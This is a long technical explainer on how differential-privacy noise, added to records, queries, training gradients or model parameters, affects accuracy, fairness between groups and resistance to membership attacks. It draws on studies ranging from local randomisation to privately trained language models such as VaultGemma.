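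The gain greatly weakens privacy. A phone that sent the true value with probability 0.1 and pure noise otherwise would satisfy the relaxed definition at α = 0.1, although it would expose one value in ten. That is a δ of 0.1, far too large for a serious guarantee.

*Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) reports an even larger gain under a definition based on pointwise maximal leakage, which measures how much an output improves an attacker's guess given the distribution of the data. Once ε exceeds a certain threshold, the service needs no more records than it would without privacy. Such results concern different guarantees from the one Duchi and colleagues studied, so they don't contradict that work.

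### When slight noise helps

Attenuation can improve predictions on clean queries if data are scarce. A model trained on few records tends to overfit, learning accidents of those records along with the real pattern. A common remedy is regularisation, which limits how closely the model fits its training data. Ridge regression, for example, penalises large slopes. With one input, it divides the covariance by V(x) + λ instead of V(x), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Input noise has the same average effect on the slope, with the noise variance σ² in place of λ.

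Suppose the true slope is 1, V(x) is 1, and the random error in y has a standard deviation of 10. With 100 records, the learned slope is typically off by about 1, which adds about 1 to the mean squared error on new records. Noise with a variance of 0.1 in the training inputs reduces this added error to about 0.92, and noise with a variance of 1 reduces it to about 0.75, because shrinking the slope removes more variance than it adds in bias. With 10,000 records, the added bias exceeds the reduction in variance. The added error is 0.01 without noise, 0.017 with a noise variance of 0.1, and 0.26 with a noise variance of 1.

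Privacy noise is seldom small enough to bring this benefit. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, Laplace noise with a tenth of the feature's variance means an ε of about 15, which is very weak protection. At ε = 1, the noise has 24 times the feature's variance. Ridge regression also achieves the same shrinkage without adding randomness, and the service can tune its strength. If privacy noise raises a model's accuracy in an experiment, the most likely explanations are that the gain was due to chance or that the undistorted model needed more regularisation.

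### Small groups of users

The loss of effective sample size hurts small groups most. Suppose 2% of a million users walk with a cane and have their own movement patterns. The service has 20,000 records from them, but at ε = 0.5 and d = 50 these are only as informative as about 100 noise-free records. The other users' records are equivalent to about 4,900. Noise multiplies the random error by the same factor in both groups, but a model may work tolerably with 4,900 records and fail with 100.

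If users also randomise their group membership, the group can become almost indistinguishable from everyone else in the data. At ε = 1, 73% of cane users would report using a cane, but so would 27% of everyone else. Only about 5% of the people who report using a cane would actually use one.

Under central differential privacy, the data holder adds noise once to each group's result, which distorts the results of small groups more than those of large ones. According to *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026), the ratio of this noise to the sampling error is proportional to 1/(ε√n), where n is the size of the group. For a share near one half at ε = 0.1, the noise is 0.28 times the sampling error in a group of 10,000 and 2.8 times in a group of 100.

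### Gaps between groups

Studies disagree about whether noise widens or narrows the gaps between groups. Much of the disagreement arises because they distort different parts of the data and measure different gaps.

Early evidence that noise can widen accuracy gaps between groups came from central differential privacy, with the noise added during training. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) reported larger accuracy losses for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. Classes that already had low accuracy tended to lose more. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reported an extreme case in a set of handwritten digits with few 8s, where accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for the 8s and by 7 points for the well-represented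 digits. But on two census datasets, Adult and Dutch, the smaller group did not consistently lose more.

Studies of local privacy, by contrast, have mostly found narrower gaps between groups. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025) reviewed several of them in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*. These studies typically randomise sensitive attributes, such as sex or race, and compare how often each group receives a favourable prediction.

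In *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023) tested seven local methods on three datasets. They randomised four sensitive attributes in the training data and left the labels, the other features and the test data unchanged. On the Adult data, the undistorted model predicted a high income for women 44% as often as for men. At ε = 0.25, the figure rose to about 48%, and accuracy fell by only about 1%.

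The small loss is unsurprising, since most of the data remained clean. With ε = 0.25 split evenly over four attributes, ordinary randomised response reports a person's true sex only 51.6% of the time, so randomising this attribute is almost the same as deleting it. The title is also an overstatement. On a dataset about public health insurance, the model was already 17 percentage points more accurate for the group that Arcolezi and colleagues class as unprivileged, and randomisation widened this gap to 30 points.

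Randomising group membership can narrow the gap between two groups' approval rates. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants who are alike in every other respect, and that lenders approved 60 in A and 45 in B. A model that follows the majority decision in each group approves all such applicants in A and rejects all those in B. Randomisation mixes the two sets of records. Below ε = 0.69, most of the records labelled B are approvals, so the model approves both groups. If lenders had approved only 35 in B, the model would instead reject both groups below ε = 0.41, which closes the gap without benefiting anyone in B.

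Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* that randomising group membership never widens or reverses the approval gap between applicants whose other features are the same. Their proof assumes that the model follows the majority, as in the example. The overall gap is less predictable because other features can indicate a person's group. In one synthetic dataset, a gap of 0.39 against one group became a gap of 0.46 against the other.

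Tests on real data mostly showed modest improvements. In the Compas data on criminal defendants, the gap between black and other defendants in predictions of low risk fell from 0.21 to 0.15. Results on a German credit dataset were unstable. Makhlouf and colleagues attribute this to the disadvantaged group changing with credit history, but chance may also play a part, since the dataset has only 1,000 applicants.

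Ghoukasian and Asoodeh designed the randomisation itself to reduce differences between groups. In their experiments, it reduced them more than existing local methods did, and accuracy was close to that of models without privacy protection. Their method, like those in the earlier studies, protects only the sensitive attribute.

Noise in the other features has no consistent effect on the gap between groups. In *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how well a separate model for each group could tell two classes apart after Gaussian noise was added to the features. The effect depends on the distance between the class averages and the spread around them. In one example, the averages are 16.5 apart in the first group, with a standard deviation of 2.43, and 3.3 apart in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.55. Without noise, the best possible model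 errs in 0.03% of cases in the first group and 0.13% in the second. Noise with a variance of 1 raises these rates to 0.08% and 7.4%. The second group's rate rises more because the noise is large relative to the distance between its class averages and the spread around them.

Another example from Nichani and colleagues has the opposite result. The first group starts with an error rate of 18% and the second with almost none. The same noise raises the rates to 19% and 12%, so the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 7 even though both groups are worse off. On real data, they found that the gap between men and women in the Adult data hardly changed, while the gap between two artificial groups of handwritten digits narrowed.

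## How noise in a query changes a trained model's answer

A service that trains on noisy records can collect more of them until the random errors average out. The noise in a single query doesn't average out, because the phone draws it once and the model receives only the result. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, noted that researchers tended to use differential privacy for training and encryption for queries, partly because carelessly adding noise to a query can make a trained model's predictions less accurate.

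Zheng and Hu have since developed a way to calculate how often a noisy query gets the same answer as the true query would. They assume that the model was trained on clean data and stays fixed, and that users distort only their queries.

### Three steps to a guarantee

The calculation treats the noise and the model separately and then combines them:

1. Find the probability that the noise moves a feature by no more than a distance θ. For Laplace noise on a feature between 0 and 1, this is 1 − e^(−θε).
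2. Find the robustness radius, which is the largest θ for which every input within θ of the query gets the same answer. If there are several features, each of them may move by up to θ.
3. Set θ to the robustness radius. The answer survives at least as often as the noise stays within that distance.

Zheng and Hu illustrate this with a model that has one input between 0 and 1. It answers "1" if the input lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and "2" otherwise. A query at 0.5 can move by 0.3 in either direction before the answer changes, so with Laplace noise the answer survives with probability at least

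1 − e^(−0.3ε)

This is 0.03 at ε = 0.1, 0.26 at ε = 1 and 0.45 at ε = 2. To keep the answer 80% of the time, the user needs an ε of about 5.4. (Zheng and Hu print 0.46 and 5.2, slightly different from what their formula gives.)

For a simple model, the radius can be calculated from the formula for its decision boundary, the line or surface where its answer changes. For a model whose workings are unknown, Zheng and Hu estimate the radius by trial. They draw random inputs from a box around the query, count how many get a different answer, and enlarge the box until the count exceeds a small tolerance. In one example with two features, each test used about 18,000 inputs, and the estimated radius was 0.20. The guarantee is statistical because this method allows a few different answers inside the box.

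Users may struggle to apply this method to their own queries. Testing a model around a query would reveal roughly where the query lies, so Zheng and Hu suggest that users test the whole input range instead. That is feasible with two features, but with the 43 features of the phone data, testing every combination of just two values per feature would take almost nine trillion tests. A user with a copy of the model could find the radius privately, but could also run the model on the phone and not need to send the query. The method is more useful to a service's designers, who can apply it to typical records when they choose a noise mechanism and a value of ε.

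### Surviving answers and correct answers

The guarantee concerns whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is right. If a model is 85% accurate on clean queries and noise leaves each correct answer unchanged 80% of the time, accuracy on noisy queries is at least 68%. It can be somewhat higher because noise occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one.

A high survival rate can also be worthless. Suppose a user of the model above has a true value of 0.1, so the right answer is "2", and the phone clips noisy values to the range from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.1 the answer survives 97% of the time, but only because the noise is so strong that the phone nearly always sends exactly 0 or 1, and the model answers "2" to both. The model therefore gives almost everybody the answer "2", including 97% of users whose true value is 0.5, who should get "1".

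### Why the guarantee is a lower bound

The guarantee is exact for the query at 0.5, because any value more than 0.3 away gets the wrong answer. Usually the answer stays correct more often than guaranteed. A query at 0.4 has a radius of only 0.2, because the nearest edge is at 0.2, but noise can raise it by up to 0.4 without changing the answer. At ε = 2, the guarantee for this query is 33%, but the answer stays correct 44% of the time.

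The radius describes the worst direction, but noise often moves an input in a different direction. Noise can even move an input past a region where the model answers wrongly and into another where it answers correctly, as when the user at 0.1 sends a 1.

### Queries near a decision boundary

A query close to a boundary needs only a little noise to cross it. The following table gives exact survival rates in the same example for three queries that should all get the answer "1":

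| Query | Distance to nearest edge | ε = 50 | ε = 20 | ε = 5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 78% | 45% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 99.7% | 93% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.21 | 0.01 | 70% | 59% | 50% | 36% |

At ε = 50, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.03, but it changes the answer to the query at 0.21 in 30% of cases. It rarely changes the answers to the other two. As the noise grows, the answer to the query at 0.30 starts to change too, and then the answer to the middle query. By ε = 2, the noise is wider than the whole region, and the query's starting point matters much less.

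In the activity service, noise first changes the answers for windows that resemble two activities, such as a slow jog that looks like a brisk walk. Accuracy may fall by less than the share of answers that change, because models tend to be least reliable near the boundary between classes. If a two-class model is right only 55% of the time there, changing its answers makes it right 45% of the time.

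### Many features

When a query has d features with independent noise on each, the guarantee requires every one of them to stay within the radius. For Laplace noise it becomes

(1 − e^(−θε))^d

where ε is the privacy parameter for each feature and the total for the query is dε. With a radius of 0.3, this gives:

| Features | Guarantee at ε = 2 per feature | ε per feature for an 80% guarantee | Total ε for an 80% guarantee |
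|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 12.7 | 127 |
| 49 | 10^−17 | 18.0 | 881 |

If the total is fixed instead, the guarantee shrinks even faster. Splitting a total of 2 evenly across ten features leaves 0.2 for each, and the guarantee falls below one in a trillion.

The true survival rate can be much higher than these figures. For example, a model might answer "1" if the average of 49 features exceeds 0.5. A query with every feature at 0.8 has a radius of 0.3, because the answer changes if every feature falls by that much. Independent noise almost never lowers the average that far, because it partly cancels out across features. At ε = 2 per feature, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71 in each feature but only 0.10 in the average. Without clipping, the answer survives about 99.8% of the time, although the guaranteed rate is practically zero.

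*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that when the boundary between two answers is nearly flat, the random noise needed to change the answer is about √d times as long as the shortest distance from the input to the boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions. When d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest route, so most of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. The paper also tests image-recognition networks against the most damaging change within a randomly chosen set of directions. Their average tolerance was within 10% of the theoretical prediction.

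The length of an independent noise vector also grows by the same factor of √d as features are added, so the two effects cancel. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) likewise relates tolerance of Gaussian noise to the distance from the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the chance that the answer stays the same depends on the ratio of this distance to the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, however many features there are. The answer stays the same 98% of the time when the ratio is 2, 84% when it is 1 and 69% when it is 0.5.

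To keep the same level of differential privacy as features are added, each feature needs more noise. The 99.8% in the example assumes a total ε of 98, which gives no meaningful protection. If the 49 features share a total ε of 2, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of about 5, and the answer stays the same 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Image classifiers can lose accuracy quickly as noise increases, even under a much weaker privacy guarantee. Tian and Tandon (2024), in *Inference Privacy*, added Gaussian noise to photographs before a trained network sorted them into ten classes. They set ε to 1, but the guarantee covered only pairs of images within a chosen distance of each other. At a distance of 0.01, the network was still 94% accurate, compared with about 95% without noise. At 0.1, which takes ten times as much noise, accuracy fell to 27%. On a similar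 dataset with 100 classes, it fell from 79% to 6%. Further training on noisy images raised accuracy on the ten-class task from 27% to 67%.

A distance of 0.1 gives only slight protection. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, and if these run from 0 to 1, the guarantee does not cover two images that differ by 0.002 in every value. Local differential privacy must make any two photographs hard to tell apart, which takes hundreds of times as much noise.

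### Two refinements

Zheng and Hu refine their guarantee in two ways. One is to replace the box around the query with a robustness hyperrectangle, a box whose sides can have different lengths. They build it by pushing each side of the original box outwards for as long as the answer stays the same. In their example with two features, the query is at 0.5 on both and the radius is 0.20, so the original box runs from 0.3 to 0.7 on both features and the enlarged one from 0 to 0.7. With clipped Laplace noise at ε = 2 per feature, this raises the guarantee from 11% to 44%. Another valid hyperrectangle, from 0 to 0.55 on one feature and 0 to 0.8 on the other, gives 40%.

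A long side also identifies a feature that users can distort without changing the answer. If the answer stays the same across the feature's whole range, users can even replace the value at random. *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection* (2021) had already used this idea, concentrating noise on features that are irrelevant to the task. It reported that the accuracy of predicting a sensitive attribute fell by up to 48.5%, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1%. Those figures measure protection against particular predictions, whereas ε limits what any observer can learn.

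The other refinement weakens the privacy guarantee. Under what Zheng and Hu call PAC local differential privacy (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the ε limit may fail with probability δ. One way to use this allowance is to send the true record with probability δ and a noisy one otherwise. If the old guarantee was ρ, the new one is

δ + (1 − δ)ρ

With δ = 0.1, a guarantee of 45% rises to about 51%, only because one query in ten is sent without noise. A phone that sends 360 windows an hour would reveal about 36 of them exactly. The relaxed definition also allows Gaussian noise at any ε. With Gaussian noise, when the limit fails, the output reveals more than ε allows but does not expose the true record outright.

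### Predictions compared with measurements

To test the predictions, Zheng and Hu trained models on three datasets and distorted some or all of the features in each query:

| Task | Features | Distorted | Models | Total ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a stroke | 6 | Age, body mass index | Logistic regression, random forest | 2–16 | 0 |
| Predict whether a bank customer leaves | 9 | Age, estimated salary | Logistic regression, random forest | 2–16 | 0.1 |
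| Recognise a handwritten digit | 49 | All pixels | Neural network | 49–392 | 0.1 |

The researchers gave each feature an ε between 1 and 8. For each setting, they made 2,000 noisy copies of a record and counted how often the model still gave the correct answer.

The formula's predictions were most accurate for logistic regression, which has a flat boundary because it adds up weighted features. For the stroke record of a 79-year-old with a body mass index of 24, the model's answer stayed the same at any body mass index as long as age, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was above 0.63. With noise from the piecewise mechanism with outputs between 0 and 1, the formula gives a 59% chance that the answer stays the same at ε = 1 per feature, 77% at ε = 2 and 91% at ε = 4. The measured rates were close to these predictions. A completely random age would have preserved the answer 37% of the time.

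A random forest combines many decision trees, so its boundary has many small steps that a single hyperrectangle cannot capture. For the same patient, the rectangle covered ages above 0.50 and body mass indices below 0.62 on the rescaled range. Measured accuracy exceeded the prediction by more than for logistic regression. The forest also did much worse on its most vulnerable records, particularly those with a rescaled age near 0.65 and body mass index near 0.3, where a small change in either could change the answer.

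For the worst record in the stroke data, some predicted lower bounds were slightly higher than the measurements, which should not happen. Zheng and Hu attribute this to sampling error, which is plausible because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be too low.

The neural network's measured accuracy was much higher than predicted, especially when ε was small. Even for the best mechanism, predicted accuracy began to rise noticeably only above ε = 4 per pixel, or 196 in total. The average over 50 images followed the same pattern. The predictions ranked the mechanisms in the right order, so they could still help a designer choose between them. But the smallest total ε tested was 49, so the experiment does not show that the network works with strong privacy.

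The piecewise mechanism generally did best. In the stroke data, the exponential mechanism, which picks an output from a grid and is more likely to pick values near the true one, came second and Laplace noise third. The researchers tried Gaussian noise only on the bank data, where it did worst. At ε = 2 and δ = 0.1, its standard deviation under their formula is 1.40, about twice that of Laplace noise. The calculation for the bank data also counts any Gaussian output outside 0 to 1 as a failure. However, clipping negative values to 0 would have preserved the answer for the customer they examined, because that answer was stable down to an age of 0.

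No mechanism is best for every query. Zheng and Hu found that the square wave mechanism, another piecewise method, did better when ε was 2 and the radius was at most 0.1. On a second stroke record, randomised response did better than the square wave mechanism above ε = 6 per feature. In the example with one input, the piecewise mechanism at ε = 2 is far better than Laplace noise for a query at 0.5. For a query at 0.1, clipped Laplace noise preserves the answer 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the piecewise mechanism, because clipping sends many values to the ends of the range, where the answer is also "2".

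## Noise in the data, during training or in the finished model

The methods described so far add noise to each person's data before the service receives it. A service that holds the true data can instead add noise to the adjustments it makes during training, or to the finished model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. Adding noise at these later stages usually lowers accuracy much less, but it doesn't protect people from the service itself, which sees their true data.

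### Why later noise can be smaller

The noise has to hide the effect of any one record on what the service releases. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal define the sensitivity of a calculation as the largest change in its result that altering one record can cause. Laplace noise needs a scale equal to that sensitivity divided by ε.

Suppose a service wants the average of a feature between 0 and 1 over 10,000 people, at ε = 1. If each person adds noise to their own value, the noise leaves an error of 0.014 in the average, as calculated earlier. If a trusted holder first calculates the true average, one person can change it by at most 1/10,000, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.00014 is enough, which is 100 times smaller. With n people the ratio is √n, so for a million people it is 1,000.

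For a feature spread evenly over its range, the sampling error is about 0.003. The holder's noise is negligible by comparison, but the noise added separately by 10,000 people is five times the sampling error.

The same reasoning applies to a whole model. A naive Bayes classifier stores the mean and standard deviation of each feature for each class, and assigns a new record to the class that makes its values most probable, treating the features as independent. With 50 features between 0 and 1, each record affects 100 of the stored numbers, so a total ε of 1 leaves ε = 0.01 for each number. With 1,000 training records per class, the noise added to each stored mean then has a standard deviation of 0.14. If people instead add Laplace noise to their own records at the same total ε, the error in each mean is about 2.2. The stored standard deviations also come out near 71 instead of below 1, and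 more records don't correct that.

### Clipping and noising gradients

A neural network, which passes each record through layers of adjustable weights, has no such simple averages to protect. Training adjusts its parameters in many small steps. For each record, the algorithm calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the error on that record changes with each parameter. In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced the usual way of making this private, called differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It works as follows:

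1. The service draws a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient for each one.
2. It clips the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the service shortens it to length C without changing its direction. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of Cσ to each number in the sum. The factor σ is called the noise multiplier.
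4. It divides the result by the batch size, adjusts the parameters accordingly and starts again with a new batch.

Without clipping, one unusual record could produce a gradient of any size, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. The drawback of clipping is that it reduces the influence of the records the model predicts worst.

Each training step reveals a little about the data, so the noise must be large enough to protect the data across all the steps. Jarin and Eshete (2021), in *DP-UTIL*, give the standard rule that the noise level σ must be at least proportional to q√T/ε, where q is the share of the records in each batch and T is the number of steps. Four times as many steps therefore need only twice as much noise in each. According to *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026), the extra error from this noise grows as 1/ε² when ε is small, so halving ε quadruples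 it, but the model approaches its final error just as fast.

Noise added during training also has a minimum level below which its protection can be weak. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that for a single pass through the data in M steps, an attacker who sees every noisy update can gain a large advantage unless the noise level σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M). For 1,000 steps the threshold is 0.27. Below it, such an attacker could tell whether a particular record was in the data with false-positive and false-negative rates both at 28% or less, compared with 50% for guessing. In their experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy substantially. The result concerns the worst case, and an attacker who sees only the finished model knows much less.

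Ertan and van Dijk also point out a common flaw in published values of ε. Most programs shuffle the records and work through them in that order, but their users calculate ε as if every batch were an independent random draw. The provable privacy guarantee for shuffling is weaker, so the stated ε can be too low.

### The 2020 comparison

Zhao, Kaafar and Kourtellis (2020), in *Not one but many Tradeoffs*, tested noise in all three places on the same data. They trained both naive Bayes classifiers and neural networks on noisy records, but added noise during training only for the neural networks and to the finished model's parameters only for naive Bayes. Because neither algorithm went through all three tests, the results can't separate the effect of where the noise is added from the effect of the algorithm.

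Each test used 10,000 training records, 10,000 test records and one of eleven values of ε from 0.01 to 1000. The synthetic data had 50 features and between 2 and 200 classes. The three real datasets were:

- CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, which the researchers reduced to 50 numbers each and sorted into 20 or 100 classes
- Purchase, which records which of 599 products each shopper bought
- Netflix, which contains viewers' ratings of 1,000 films

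For the last two, a clustering algorithm had sorted the people into 2 to 100 groups, and the models had to predict each person's group.

On the real data, models trained on noisy records did no better than guessing until ε reached about 100. Accuracy began to recover above an ε of about 1 with noisy training and about 0.1 with noisy parameters. On the synthetic data, the thresholds with noisy records were about 10 for naive Bayes and 100 for the neural network. They were about 10 with noisy training and 0.01 with noisy parameters. These thresholds are all rough, since they come from a coarse grid of values and depend partly on how one draws the graph.

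Crossing a threshold did not bring back full accuracy. Even at ε = 1000, noisy records cost naive Bayes 20% to 40% of its accuracy and the neural network 40% to 70%. With noisy training, the accuracy loss ranged from 10% to 90% depending on the dataset. The following table gives the smallest accuracy loss that any of the methods achieved on the real data:

| ε | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
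|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 80% | 95% |
| 1 | 30% | 54% | 73% |
| 10 | 14% | 4% | 14% |
| 100 | 0% | −14% | −14% |

To keep the accuracy loss to 5%, a service needed an ε between 9 and 38, depending on the number of classes. Adding noise to the parameters achieved this in every case.

An ε of 100 for noisy records gives more protection than it seems to, because it covers the whole record. It comes to 2 per feature for the photographs and 0.1 per film for the Netflix ratings. The researchers used Laplace noise, which does badly with so many features, and Gaussian noise would probably have lowered the threshold. However, their method was too lenient about labels. The published algorithm adds noise only to the features, so the stated ε doesn't cover the labels.

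In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues recommend adding noise to the records when privacy requirements are high, because it then reduces accuracy less than adding noise later. This advice fits poorly with their results. At ε = 0.01, the neural network trained on noisy records had the smallest accuracy loss for every number of classes, but that loss ranged from 32% with two classes to 96% with 100. All the methods were close to guessing at that level, and Zhao and colleagues call the resulting models useless. From ε = 10 upwards, where the models start to be worth using, noisy parameters consistently gave the smallest loss.

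The negative losses in the table mean that naive Bayes with noisy parameters was more accurate than ordinary naive Bayes, by up to 14%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that slight noise helped the model generalise to new records. If so, the gain should fade as the noise gets smaller, but with ten classes it fell only from 14% at ε = 100 to 13% at ε = 1000, where the noise was ten times weaker. A more likely cause is some other difference between the private and ordinary programs, such as how each handles features that hardly vary.

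### Attacks on the trained models

Zhao and colleagues also attacked their models to test how well the noise protected people in practice. In a membership attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Their version relies on models making predictions with higher confidence for records they were trained on. In an attribute attack, the attacker knows every feature of a record except one, tries up to ten possible values for the missing feature, and picks the value whose prediction error is closest to the model's average training error.

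They measured success as the attacker's advantage. For the membership attack this is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies, minus the share of other records that the attacker wrongly identifies as training records. Guessing gives an advantage of zero. These are the approximate values of ε above which accuracy recovered and each attack began to work on the real data:

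| Place of the noise | Accuracy | Membership attack | Attribute attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 100 | 10–500 | 100 |
| Training updates | 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Learned parameters | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |

In general, the attacks started to work at about the same noise level at which the model became useful. When the noise is added to the model's parameters, there seems to be a range of ε between 0.1 and 1 where accuracy has begun to recover and neither attack works. But at ε = 1 the best model with ten classes had still lost 54% of its accuracy. At ε = 10 it had lost only 4%, but both attacks had some success.

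The attribute attack was weaker than the membership attack. Its advantage was mostly zero or negative, and against naive Bayes with noisy parameters it was about an eighth of the membership attack's. More classes made the models more vulnerable to the membership attack but did not change the thresholds.

When noise was added during the neural network's training, the membership attack's advantage stayed below 0.008 at every ε, a tenth of its advantage against the same kind of network trained on noisy records. The attack may have been too weak for that model, since its advantage was this low even at ε = 1000, where the noise guarantees almost no privacy.

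### Equal ε is not equal protection

The three places to add noise protect people from different observers, which is the main objection to ranking them at the same ε. Adding noise to the records corresponds roughly to local differential privacy, which protects people from the service as well as from those who see the model. Adding it later corresponds roughly to central differential privacy, which protects them only from those who see the model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, but their graphs still put all three on the same scale.

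That scale also understates how well noisy records protect against outsiders. Someone who sees only the model sees the combined effect of 10,000 noisy records, which reveals much less about one person than that person's own noisy record does. In the earlier example of an average, the result contains the same amount of noise whether each of 10,000 people uses ε = 100 or a trusted holder uses ε = 1, so an outsider who sees only the average learns about equally little. The attack results fit this pattern, since the membership attack on naive Bayes needed an ε of around 100 with noisy records but only about 1 with noisy parameters.

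The extra accuracy loss from noisy records is therefore what people accept in exchange for not having to trust the service. For an average over 10,000 people at ε = 1, the noise is 100 times larger than if it were added at the end. Counting sampling error as well, the service would need about 250,000 noisy records to match the precision of 10,000 true ones with noise added at the end, which is the loss of effective sample size described earlier. People who already trust the service with their data would gain nothing from accepting this loss. For everyone else, adding noise later is more accurate but doesn't solve the problem, because the service they distrust still receives their true data.

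### When later noise costs more

Adding noise at a later stage reduces accuracy less only if a single record has little effect on the quantity being altered. Jarin and Eshete compared five places to add noise, using photographs, loan records and Covid-19 patient records. Contrary to Zhao and colleagues, they found that adding noise to the finished parameters of a logistic regression often reduced accuracy the most. On the patient records at ε = 1, it removed 20% of the model's accuracy, compared with 13% for noise in the gradients. On the loan records, the loss from noisy parameters was as high as 67% when ε was below 1.

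The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the parameters, which is an upper limit on how far one record can shift them. This limit is 2/(nλ), where n is the number of records and λ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters. With 25,000 loan records and a λ of 0.0001, it is 0.8. By comparison, one record can change the average of 25,000 values between 0 and 1 by at most 0.00004. A stronger penalty would have reduced the noise but might have made the model too simple.

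In the same study, noisy records barely lowered accuracy on the patient data at ε = 1, which seems to contradict the 2020 results. However, the noise in Jarin and Eshete's formulas for noisy records shrinks as the number of records grows. Noise that protects people from the service cannot shrink this way, because it has to hide each record regardless of how many others there are. Their result therefore applies to protection against outsiders.

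Of the five places to add noise, adding it to each prediction reduced accuracy the least, with practically no loss for logistic regression at ε = 1 or higher. This method split the training data into 30 or 40 parts, trained a separate model on each and added noise to the count of the models' votes. One person's record can affect only one model's vote. But the noise is calculated to protect privacy for a single answer, and a service that answers thousands of queries this way weakens that protection with each one.

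Park, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Multi-Class Support Vector Machine with Differential Privacy*, compared noisy gradients with noisy parameters more fairly, because they used closely related models for both. A support vector machine separates classes with boundaries that leave as wide a gap as possible. On data from wearable activity sensors, accuracy at ε = 1 was 88.9% with noisy parameters and 90.8% with noisy gradients. At ε = 8, it was 89.8% with noisy parameters and 96.2% with noisy gradients. On recordings of spoken letters at ε = 1, accuracy was 26% with noisy parameters and 44% with noisy gradients.

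Noisy gradients usually gave higher accuracy than noisy parameters, but the two were about equal on handwritten digits, and noisy parameters did slightly better on a set of university web pages at ε = 2 and ε = 4. The design of the algorithm mattered at least as much as where the noise was added. At ε = 1, an older method that also adds noise to the parameters reached only 18% accuracy on the digits, compared with 88% for Park and colleagues' method.

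### Language models trained with noise

Since 2025, much of the new evidence on noisy training has come from language models, which learn to predict missing or upcoming words. These models and their datasets are far larger than those in the 2020 comparison. The larger datasets help because they allow larger batches, and the noise in each step is divided by the batch size.

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise and estimated how best to use a given amount of computing power, data and ε. With noise, the best model is usually at least ten times smaller than without it. For 10²² arithmetic operations, they put the best size at about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion for ordinary training. The computing power saved by training a smaller model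 goes into larger batches.

McKenna and colleagues found that, with data from 100 million people and ε = 1, using more computing power hardly improves the model beyond about 10²⁰ operations unless ε or the number of people also rises. Even at ε = 1000, which offers no meaningful protection against membership attacks, the best balance between model size and training data was closer to that for ε = 1 than to that for training without noise.

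Google used this research to build VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters released in September 2025. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement lists less stable training, much larger batches and higher computing costs among the effects of the noise. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε ≤ 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so someone whose writing fills 20 sequences is protected only at ε = 40.

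The batches contained about 518,000 sequences each, and the noise multiplier σ was 0.61. The noise added to each number in the average gradient was about a millionth of the clipping limit. Across the model's billion parameters, this adds up to a noise vector about 4% as long as the limit. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, the noise vector would have been 19 times as long as the limit, and so much larger than the gradient. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of about 20 for training without noise.

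The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without noise, and with a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. These are the percentages of correct answers on four tests:

| Test | Chance level | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 25 | 51.1 | 71.3 | 51.8 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 25 | 47.9 | 61.0 | 39.1 |
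| Social situations (SIQA) | 33 | not given | 49.3 | 46.2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | about 0 | 6.0 | 39.8 | 11.2 |

VaultGemma's accuracy is 6% lower than Gemma 3's on social situations, 27% lower on the science questions, 36% lower on choosing a continuation and 72% lower on trivia. Some of this gap may have causes other than private training, since VaultGemma used the training data and older methods of the Gemma 2 series. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as those trained without privacy protection roughly five years earlier.

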